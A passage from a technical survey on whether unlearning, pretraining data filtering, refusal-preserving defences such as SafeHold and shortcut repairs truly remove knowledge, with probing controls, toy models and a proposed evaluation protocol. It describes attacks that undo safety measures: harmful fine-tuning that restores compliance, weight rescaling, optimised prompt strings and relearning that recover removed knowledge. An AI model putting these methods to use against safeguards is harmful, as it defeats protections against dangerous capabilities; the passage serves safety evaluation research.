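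The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's representations of harmful text.

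Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues tested another project's models, trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to comply can emerge without any particular document.

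Removing whole documents from the training data discards useful text and misses short unwanted passages in the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which is evidence against the worry that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it.

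*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by adding one step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters to the unfiltered model's loss.

| Method | Medical text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
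| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER therefore makes medicine about 20 times harder to learn than for a model that had seen little of it. As with UNSIR and a tied head, the repaired model relearns more slowly than the reference model, which is a sign that the knowledge is actively suppressed and not just absent. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

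The 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million. But the two studies used different models and subjects, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the attacker's learning rate to make recovery as fast as possible. They also measured how well the model predicts medical text. Its predictions may improve as it picks up vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions correctly.

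Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found a further problem. Different weights can give exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by uv. Setting u = v = 1 or u = 4, v = 1/4 gives uv = 1. But a small training step changes uv at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second.

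Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the models' weights on the same principle, without changing any answers. After its weights were rescaled, the filtered model learned the training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one. When they rescaled the unfiltered model instead, it learned more slowly than the filtered one. These attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, and the rescaled filtered model still did somewhat worse on new questions. The retest weakens the claim that the filtered model learned slowly because it lacked knowledge, though it doesn't suggest that the model already contained the answers.

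An alternative to filtering is to train the unwanted knowledge into a separate set of parameters and then delete them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this took as many fine-tuning steps to undo as strict filtering did. When the comparison controlled for general performance, it took about as many as a weaker filter did.

### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Many defences try to make refusals survive fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences, against nine kinds of attack, searching for the most effective settings of each. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering general ability by at most 10%. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often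 report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

The problem is easier if the developer runs the fine-tuning and the customer supplies only the data. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* by fine-tuning code-writing models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. In the three models they probed, the information needed to refuse was still available, since a linear probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Yet the models complied with at least 96% of the harmful requests in one test.

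Their defence, SafeHold, uses eight fixed harmful requests and one standard refusal. Every training step minimises

customer's loss + 0.6 × anchoring loss + refusal loss.

The anchoring loss measures how far the model's predictions for the first token of its answer have moved from the original model's. The refusal loss covers every token of the standard refusal, and is needed because making a refusal opening likely doesn't ensure that the rest of the answer is safe. After harmful fine-tuning, one model gave refusal openings a probability of at least 90% on 32 requests, but still wrote harmful content for 22 of them.

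| Training | Average rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% |
| With anchoring only | 71.9% |
| With anchoring and the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| With the full refusal only | 43.3% |
| SafeHold | 23.1% |

Five rival defences left rates of harmful answers between 47.4% and 93.9%. SafeHold's models also refused only 2.7% of harmless requests and wrote working code slightly more often than the original models. However, the rate of harmful answers is sensitive to the weight on the refusal loss. For one model, it was 34.8% at the chosen weight, 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at double. A developer might not find the right weight without testing on harmful requests like those in the evaluation.

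SafeHold also doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and trains the model without the two extra terms. It protects refusals during one training run but doesn't make the finished model harder to change.

### What carries over to shortcuts

| Approach | Computing | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean-feature unlearning | A few passes of fine-tuning | Labelled images of the class to forget |
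| Distillation after unlearning | 60–80% of retraining for the strongest result | Some examples of the unwanted ability and a great deal of unlabelled data |
| Filtering before pretraining | A full training run, plus less than 1% for O'Brien and colleagues' filter | The unwanted subject, before training starts |
| SafeHold | Eight extra short texts in every training step | Harmful requests, a suitable refusal and control of the fine-tuning |

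None of these experiments dealt with a cue present in every input, such as the background of a photograph. Class-mean-feature unlearning removes one of the classifier's output classes, but "water" is not an output class in a bird classifier. Filtering out every picture with water would remove most of the waterbirds, and the network would still be given pictures with water when people used it. Connectivity-based fine-tuning targets shortcuts, but it requires images both with and without the cue.

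Distillation can even bring a shortcut back. Take the two-number model after last-layer retraining, when its score is c. Suppose we train a new head to copy this score, using only pictures in which b equals c. The weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that do so are (1/5, 2/5). The student's score is then

c/5 + 4b/5,

which follows the background whenever bird and background disagree. The teacher ignored the background, but on these pictures a student that uses it gives exactly the same scores. Adding waterbirds on land and landbirds on water gives a second condition, w₁ − 2w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (1, 0). These pictures need no labels, because the teacher supplies the scores.

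SafeHold's approach is easier to apply to learned shortcuts. A developer could include some balanced pictures in every later training step, so that relying on the background always raised the loss. But the network might memorise a small, fixed set of pictures, so the developer would probably need a larger and more varied one.

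## If something can be recovered, was it never removed?

After many repairs, a probe can still read the unwanted feature, or a little training brings the old behaviour back. It is tempting to conclude that the repair removed nothing. That conclusion rests on an argument with three steps:

1. If a probe can read a feature after the repair, the information is still in the model.
2. If the information is in the model, the model can use it.
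3. If the model can use it, the repair has not removed it.

Each step has exceptions. The argument works best for facts and worst for shortcuts, whose cue arrives with the input.

### Did the probe find the feature or work it out?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed partly because it has learned to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a probe that learned to recognise water from raw pixels would show only that the water is visible in the photograph.

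Their check is a control task, which has the same form as the real task but random answers. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they draw a random label for each word in the vocabulary and use it wherever that word appears. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

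| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech. But the largest one can also memorise most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

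Other researchers dispute how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word the same label everywhere, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The task therefore rewards pure memorising and bears little resemblance to real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures only the probe. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. To memorise a label for each word, a probe must first identify the word, and it gets that information from the representation.

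Memorising is less of a worry with image classifiers, because the test pictures are new. But a probe can still compute something that the model never did. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, p and q, each 1 or −1, whose product is the background b. Neither number alone gives any clue to b. A linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing, while a small neural network can learn to multiply the two numbers and get b right every time. The representation therefore contains the background, but no linear head can fully recover it.

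Running the same probe on an untrained encoder gives some idea of how much of the score comes from the input and the probe. For this reason, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) included an untrained network and one trained only on everyday photographs among its comparisons.

### Features a model encodes without needing them

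A linear head could use anything that a linear probe can read, but the model's own head may ignore it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode features that are useless for their task. For one training set, they kept only MultiNLI sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular, then compared networks trained on these sets with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

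The table shows probe accuracy for one of the four types of network they tried. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Property never varies in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The comparison suggests that the usefulness of tense to the task accounts for about a tenth of a point of the 82.9%, so that score alone doesn't show that the task taught the network to keep track of tense. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When the embeddings were random at the start, the two scores for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%. In an artificial task with strings of letters, networks even encoded whether a string contained a letter that the researchers had inserted at random, although smaller networks did so less.

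The experiment shows that tense didn't help in training, but the answers could still depend on it. Fine-tuning the two-number model on pictures without a background leaves its old weight on the background in place. Likewise, a network trained only on the past tense might respond arbitrarily to the present tense.

### Taking a feature away to see whether the model used it

Amnesic probing tests more directly whether a model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final representation using INLP, which deletes the directions that linear probes use, and then passed the result to BERT's own word predictor. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, the predictor chose the correct word about 94% of the time, because in this test BERT's input included the word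 it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest class) | Word prediction without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, broad classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

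A probe can recover where phrases start and end from BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information. Removing parts of speech hurts prediction far more than removing random directions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt prediction, although six is a small sample. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the point where they removed the information. The result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden. When it was, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

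A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than no fall. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's directions then also harms performance on the main task.

A variant of the two-number model shows how. Let the encoder output (c, sb), where s is 1 for a faint background and 3 for a clear one. Suppose that bird and background always match when the background is faint, but only usually when it is clear. A background probe with weights (0, 1) is never wrong. For pictures with water, the two conditions that matter to a maximum-margin probe come from waterbirds on faint water and landbirds on clear water:

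w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are (1/2, 1/2), so the trained probe gives the bird's number the same weight as the background's. INLP now deletes this direction. A bird head with weights (1, 0), which ignored the background before, computes

(c − sb)/2.

With a clear background this is (c − 3b)/2, and its sign depends only on b, so the erasure has made a clean classifier depend on the background.

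Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in practice. They applied INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a good eraser should not have changed the classifiers' answers. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, accuracy fell to chance unless the concept and the label were uncorrelated. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial text task, one classifier relied on the concept more when its accuracy first began to fall than it had before erasure. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from such falls that the original classifiers had used the concept. This criticism weakens Elazar and colleagues' finding about parts of speech but not their finding about phrase boundaries, because accuracy did not fall in that case.

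Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found a similar gap between how well a probe can read a characteristic and how much a diagnosis depends on it. They took representations of 230,697 chest X-rays from six frozen networks and removed whatever a linear model could predict from one patient characteristic. They then refitted a linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as pneumonia. A probe could read the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001 on average. For race, the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding explained about half of the variation in these drops, and how easily a probe could read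 the characteristic explained almost none of the rest.

Kim and colleagues refitted the classifiers, so a small drop in performance shows that diagnosis does not need the characteristic, but an existing classifier may still use it. In the two-number model, the old head's predictions always follow the background, yet a head refitted on balanced data without the background still classifies every bird correctly.

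### A model that never learned the shortcut may have the cue too

A bird classifier trained on balanced pictures from the start still receives the water in each picture and may well represent it. If a readable background meant that the shortcut was present, this classifier would have a shortcut it never learned. Glocker and colleagues make the related point, about medical models, that two tasks can share the same features but weight them differently. For example, if an encoder outputs (c + b, c − b), where c represents the bird and b the background, a bird head adds the two numbers and a background head subtracts them. Each head needs both numbers, but neither answer depends on the other.

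Requiring that a probe find nothing can also force an eraser to remove too much. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two verbs. One number in the representation gives the verb, "walk" or "go", and another gives whether it is singular or plural. In the text, "walk" is always plural and "go" is always singular. Setting the second number to zero is the correct erasure, but a probe can still predict singular or plural from the first. Preventing that would require erasing the verb too. Guerner and colleagues therefore measure what remains as if the two numbers varied independently, which breaks the correlation without erasing the verb.

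### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe doesn't show that a feature is gone, either. A linear probe fails on p and q above, although together they determine the background. A probe can also fail on a feature that the model still uses. After LEACE on correlated pictures, the two-number model's bird score was c − 0.9b. A background probe trained on that score performs at chance, but the score still changes with the background. Glocker and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a successful probe is at least necessary for showing that a model uses a feature, and compare probing to a medical test that never misses a case.

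Training against a probe has the same weakness. In adversarial removal, an encoder learns to do the main task while making a probe for the concept fail. Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps the concept can give exactly the same probe accuracy as one that drops it. For example, suppose one encoder outputs c and another outputs c + b/2. Both outputs always have the sign of c, so on balanced data a background probe that uses only the sign is right half the time with either encoder, even though the second output contains the background. Training on the main task can even favour the encoder that keeps the concept, because using the concept can increase the margin.

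In experiments on MultiNLI, adversarial removal reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation words. The probe's accuracy stopped falling near the level that the correlation between concept and label would produce alone. The probe would have scored about the same on an encoder with no trace of negation words, so its accuracy could not show whether the removal had succeeded.

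### Reactivation or quick new learning?

Fine-tuning raises the same problem as a strong probe. When a behaviour returns quickly, the training may have reactivated something already in the weights or taught the behaviour from scratch.

The two-number model shows how quick new learning can be. After last-layer retraining, the head is (1, 0). Fine-tune it on pictures in which bird and background always match, using the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1.3. After one step the head is about (1.35, 0.70), and the score is

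1.35c + 1.40b,

which follows the background whenever the two disagree. The shortcut is back after a single step. But a model trained on balanced pictures from the start can have the same encoder and the same head, and the same step would give it the shortcut for the first time. Without this comparison, the fast return would look like proof that the repair had only hidden something.

For this reason, Yong and colleagues gave the same five pictures to their retrained image classifiers as to the unlearned ones. They also used their ten retrained models to set a normal range on six measures of the representation. An eleventh retrained model gave an inconclusive result on one measure, so even a model that had never seen the class did not pass every check. They treat a result outside the range as evidence that a model differs from a retrained one, but they do not treat a result inside it as proof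 that the model has forgotten the class.

With language models, researchers can instead choose fine-tuning data that could not have taught the answers, as Deeb and Roger did. Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) found that training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. Rephrasing the questions without changing the weights could also raise accuracy more than tenfold. Some of the recovery may come from repairing general damage to the model, but repair alone can't supply a missing fact.

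Recovery after fine-tuning is harder to interpret when the training data are related to the forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that all of its harmless fine-tuning sets partly reversed unlearning, and that sets with more overlap reversed it more. Those sets may be better at reactivating old knowledge, but they may also teach more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence form matters as well as topic. Training on sentences with the same form as the forgotten material, but about different people or things, can bring back forgotten answers. This points to reactivation, because the training sentences do not contain those answers.

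This fits the explanation, which *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) takes from earlier work, that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a shared route for retrieving facts but leaves the facts themselves in place. The paper tests J-Access, an estimate of how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains before any relearning. Models with higher J-Access recovered more, with a correlation of 0.33 after controlling for how well they had seemed to forget and for their general performance. But J-Access could not predict which facts would return, so it can't be used to confirm that any particular fact is gone.

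### Why availability can still be a risk

Some researchers count a readable feature as a problem even if the current model ignores it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease classifiers for several kinds of medical image encode age, race and sex, and links this encoding to unequal performance across groups. Models also change after release. A hospital might replace the head or fine-tune the network on its own patients, whose records may contain a correlation that the developer never saw. After Kim and colleagues applied linear removal, a small neural network could still read sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, and they note that a fine-tuned head might use what remains. Similarly, *BLUR* reports that ordinary fine-tuning with no hostile intent can undo unlearning in language models.

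This is a good reason to care about availability, but it shows only that a model could easily learn the shortcut, which may be equally true of a model that never had it. A developer can reduce that risk by controlling later training or by hiding the feature from whoever does that training. Neither precaution depends on whether the original repair worked.

A readable feature also does not have to be the cause of unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore measures how strongly a model encodes a characteristic and tests whether that correlates with its fairness. Kim and colleagues' results show why this check is needed. Across their six networks, linearly removing race reduced the average AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

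### Which sense of removal matters?

Users of a bird classifier want the same answer for the same bird on any background, so the model's reliance on the background matters most. It does them no harm if the background can still be decoded from the model's features, as long as the output layer stays unchanged. If the model quickly relearns the shortcut from pictures that contain it, that is evidence against the repair only if a reference model learns it more slowly.

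For a protected attribute such as race, the answer depends on what the hospital shares. If it shares only diagnoses, what matters is whether they depend on race and whether errors fall unequally across racial groups. Erasing race from the representation may not fix either problem. If the hospital shares the representations themselves, the harm is that recipients can recover race from them, using any probe they like. The hospital then has to consider nonlinear probes and what a probe can learn about race among patients with the same diagnosis.

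A **dangerous fact** should be absent from the weights and hard to put back. If the model can recover the fact without being taught it again, removal has clearly failed. Comparing the model with one trained without certain documents is only a partial test, because other documents may contain the same fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates undoing the effect of particular training examples from removing a wider behaviour that those examples only illustrate. Removing a dangerous fact requires the second. An attacker also cares about the total effort of recovery, so matching a model trained without those documents offers little protection if that model can learn the fact in an afternoon.

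Developers add a refusal habit to a model, so most safety training should be judged by whether the model refuses in unfamiliar settings and after a bad start, not by whether it can still write a harmful answer. If others can fine-tune the model, it also matters how much training it takes to make it comply. A quick return to compliance is a safety problem whether the training reactivated an old habit or taught a new one.

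## What would an adequate test of a real fix be?

Each measurement covered so far can be misleading on its own, so an adequate test combines several and also runs each on a reference model. The test has to start from a precise claim, because the claim determines which results count as failures.

### The claim and its reference model

The developer should first say which kind of removal they claim. They might claim that the answers no longer depend on the cue, that probes of a stated kind can't detect the cue, or that the old behaviour is as hard to bring back as to teach for the first time.

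The claim also determines the reference model. For Waterbirds, it can be a network trained on pictures in which the background carries no information about the bird. For unlearning, the distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* gives two possible references, a model retrained without the particular examples or one retrained without any example of the behaviour. Suppose a developer deletes a hundred aeroplane pictures and thousands more stay in the training set. A network retrained without the hundred will recognise aeroplanes about as well as before, so a method that changes almost nothing is correct by the first reference. A network retrained without any aeroplanes would never label a picture "aeroplane".

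Next, the developer should check that the reference model passes the test. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows why, for a language model that should forget some of its fine-tuning texts. A common check compares the model's loss on those texts with its loss on texts it never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means that the loss doesn't distinguish the two sets, and researchers often take this as evidence of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder repeated the fine-tuning of a small Qwen model without the texts to be forgotten. On a set of book excerpts, the AUC was 0.257, so the check would have rejected a model that was never fine-tuned on those texts.

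The comparison texts were probably the problem, because they came from books that were probably not in the base model's pretraining data, while the forgotten texts came from books that probably were. When the comparison texts came from the same pool as the forgotten ones, the AUC was 0.523.

### The tests in order

1. Measure worst-group accuracy on balanced data. A low score shows that the model fails some group, though not that the cue is the reason. A high score shows that the answers are usually right, but the cue may still influence them.
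2. Change only the cue, and compare the model's scores as well as its answers. This is the kind of intervention that defines mechanistic similarity. If the score moves, the model still relies on the cue, provided that the edit changed nothing else. A crudely pasted background can itself become a new cue.
3. Repeat these tests with other cues and in other contexts. On UrbanCars, suppressing one shortcut strengthened another, and safety training on chats left misbehaviour in agentic tasks. This step can find such problems but can't rule out those that nobody thought to look for.
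4. Train several families of probe on the representation, and use control tasks and an untrained encoder to judge their scores. Success shows that the cue is available. Failure shows only that these probes couldn't read it from the data they had.
5. Freeze the encoder and refit the head on biased data. This shows how easily a later user could recreate the shortcut, but a network that never learned it may do no better.
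6. Fine-tune the model lightly on related data, and separately on unrelated data. If the behaviour returns after training that could not have taught it, the model had kept it in some form. If it returns only after training on related data, the model may have learned it again.
7. Give the reference models the same probes, examples, training steps and search for good settings, and compare the results.

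### The tests on the two-number model

The table compares the original two-number model, whose encoder outputs (c, 2b) for bird c and background b, with three repaired versions. One has a new head, (1, 0). The other two keep the old head, (1, 2), and place a LEACE eraser in front of it. One eraser was fitted on balanced data and the other on data in which bird and background match 95% of the time.

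The probe rows use balanced pictures for both training and scoring. In the last three rows, further training changes only the head, and the single steps use a learning rate of 1.3.

| Test | Original | New head | Eraser, balanced data | Eraser, 95% biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | c + 4b | c | c | c − 0.9b |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that flip with the background | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
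| Change in score when the background flips | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Worst-group accuracy, background twice as strong | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Linear probe for background, AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nonlinear probe for background, AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst-group accuracy, head refitted where b = c | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy, one step where b = c | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
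| Worst-group accuracy, one step without backgrounds | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the original model from the three repairs, but neither it nor the number of flipped answers distinguishes the repairs from each other. The change in score shows that the model with the biased eraser still uses the background. This matters because if the background signal doubles, that model's score becomes c − 1.8b, so a waterbird on water scores −0.8 and the model calls it a landbird.

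The choice of data also affects the probes. On balanced pictures, a linear probe gets an AUC of 0.75 after we apply the biased eraser. If we trained the probe on the 95% data used to fit that eraser, it would learn nothing.

The new head and the balanced eraser produce identical scores, so no test of the answers can distinguish them. Probes can distinguish them, and so can refitting the head. But the erasers pass the refitting test only if they are left in place.

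A reference model trained on balanced pictures from the start can have the same encoder and the head (1, 0), in which case its results would match the new head's in every row. The balanced eraser differs from the reference because it hides the background, which the reference leaves readable.

### What the test itself might teach

Fine-tuning tests are convincing only if the tester knows what the training data could have taught. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) follows Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts design by training on paragraphs that discuss the forgotten concept without directly answering the test questions, though these paragraphs may still help a model guess the answers.

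Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, checked this with Phi-1.5, a language model released before the TOFU benchmark. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors and tested it on held-out questions. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have learned the answers before the test. An unlearned model that improved in the same way would appear to have remembered something. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays avoid this problem because knowing some of them doesn't help a model guess the others.

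Prompts can also add information. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, gets an unlearned model to answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, while specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430. The string therefore has room for the answers, though this doesn't show that it contains them. In a related experiment, they optimised a string on a small Llama model that had memorised the test, and the same string raised the accuracy of the original model, which hadn't memorised the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They propose that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add.

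Further training on unrelated data can fail to restore knowledge that better-chosen data would bring back. In one TOFU experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, training on the same topic restored none of the forgotten keywords, even after many steps, while training on sentences with the same form restored them after a few. A tester who varied only the topic would have concluded that the information was gone.

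*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for a secret that researchers had edited out of a model. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited, while fifty steps on background text from the same domain didn't bring it back at all. The paper concludes that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. But the training data contained the secret, so its quick return supports that conclusion only if a model that never saw the secret needs more steps to learn it. The paper's probe result is better evidence, because the probe could still recover the secret perfectly after the edit.

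### How different from a retrained model is too different?

Two retrained models also differ from each other, so a repaired model doesn't have to match any one of them exactly. Yong and colleagues measured this variation in image classifiers that had to forget one class. Their calibration works as follows:

1. Train ten networks without the class, each from a different random seed.
2. Choose a measurement, such as the similarity between two networks' representations of the forgotten images, and use the pairs of retrained networks to find its normal range.
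3. Draw ten networks at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the range. Repeat this 10,000 times, a procedure called bootstrapping.
4. Count how often the repaired network falls outside the range.

The verdict is "detected" if it falls outside at least 95% of the time, "no signature" if it does so at most 5% of the time, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For similarity on the forgotten images, the normal range was 0.777 to 0.836. The network unlearned with SSD scored 0.603 and fell outside the range in every resample. An eleventh retrained network, kept out of the calibration, scored 0.800 and fell outside in only 0.09% of resamples. The same retrained network fell outside the range in 18% of resamples on another measurement, the direction in which retraining had shifted the representations, so its result was inconclusive.

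The verdict is deliberately one-sided. "Detected" means the repaired model differs from retrained ones by more than chance, so the repair has left some residue, which may be knowledge of the class or damage. UNSIR failed all six measurements, but it had also cut accuracy on the other classes to 28%. "No signature" means only that this measurement found nothing unusual, and a different one might still find a residue.

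Bootstrapping also can't replace more training runs. If a normal kind of variation is missing from all ten networks, it will be missing from all 10,000 resamples. Using six measurements also makes a model that has truly forgotten more likely to fail at least one by chance.

A developer who wants to claim that two models are similar needs a different test, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin. Habbati and colleagues used one to show that SalUn's choice of weights made no meaningful difference to recovery. They set the margin in advance at five percentage points, about the size of the variation between random seeds.

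The measurement must also be able to detect a failure. Habbati and colleagues tried to recognise CIFAR-100 classes from five examples each. The retrained networks scored 25.5%, the unlearned ones between 25.5% and 27.4%, and an untrained network 22.4%. These scores are so close that matching the retrained network is weak evidence of forgetting. Habbati and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 40 classes, rather than the ten they used, to show that methods are equivalent.

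Gulati and Wunder add controls for ordinary change. They repeat the original fine-tuning with a new random seed, and separately give the model a routine update that deletes nothing. They then require each unlearned model to meet all of these conditions at once:

- The AUC for telling forgotten texts from comparison texts is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on forgotten texts rises at least half as much as it does with retraining, and the loss on retained texts changes by at most a fifth of that amount.
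- Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rises by at most 10% on both retained and new texts.

The test applies to each training run separately, because an average could pass by combining one run that forgets with another that stays useful. No tested setting of three unlearning methods passed on the dataset where the retrained model had passed the AUC check. Using the AUC alone would have accepted some models that had become much worse at predicting the retained texts.

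### When retraining doesn't define a single target

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result, but many unlearning methods use only the data to be forgotten and ignore that order.

A model with one weight shows the difficulty. Suppose that training on the same data in two different orders gives weights of 1.00 and 1.01. To unlearn an example with input x and target y, we repeatedly increase the squared error (wx − y)². With step size η, each step multiplies the gap between the two weights by

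1 + 2ηx².

If x = 1 and η = 0.05, the gap grows by 10% per step, from 0.01 to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models then give very different predictions, so they can't both be close to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine.

They found similar effects in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, placed the safety stage first, second, third or last, and then made the model unlearn its refusals. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one unlearning method lowered the log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety stage came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. In a separate experiment, unlearning one wording of a harmful answer also suppressed another wording in only two of six training orders.

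Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for these methods. This shows a limit of the methods more than a problem with retraining as a standard. In the four-stage experiment, the other three stages always came in the same order, so all four models had the same reference, a model trained on those three stages alone. The methods couldn't reliably match it without knowing the training history. The result doesn't cover methods that use the retained data.

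If the retained stages could come in different orders, the sensible choice for the reference is the order used for the original model. Even then, retraining varies randomly, so a single retrained model is only one sample of what it can produce. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retrained small language models several times on the same data. In 90% of cases, the loss on a given fact, relative to the base model, moved by no more than 0.93 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

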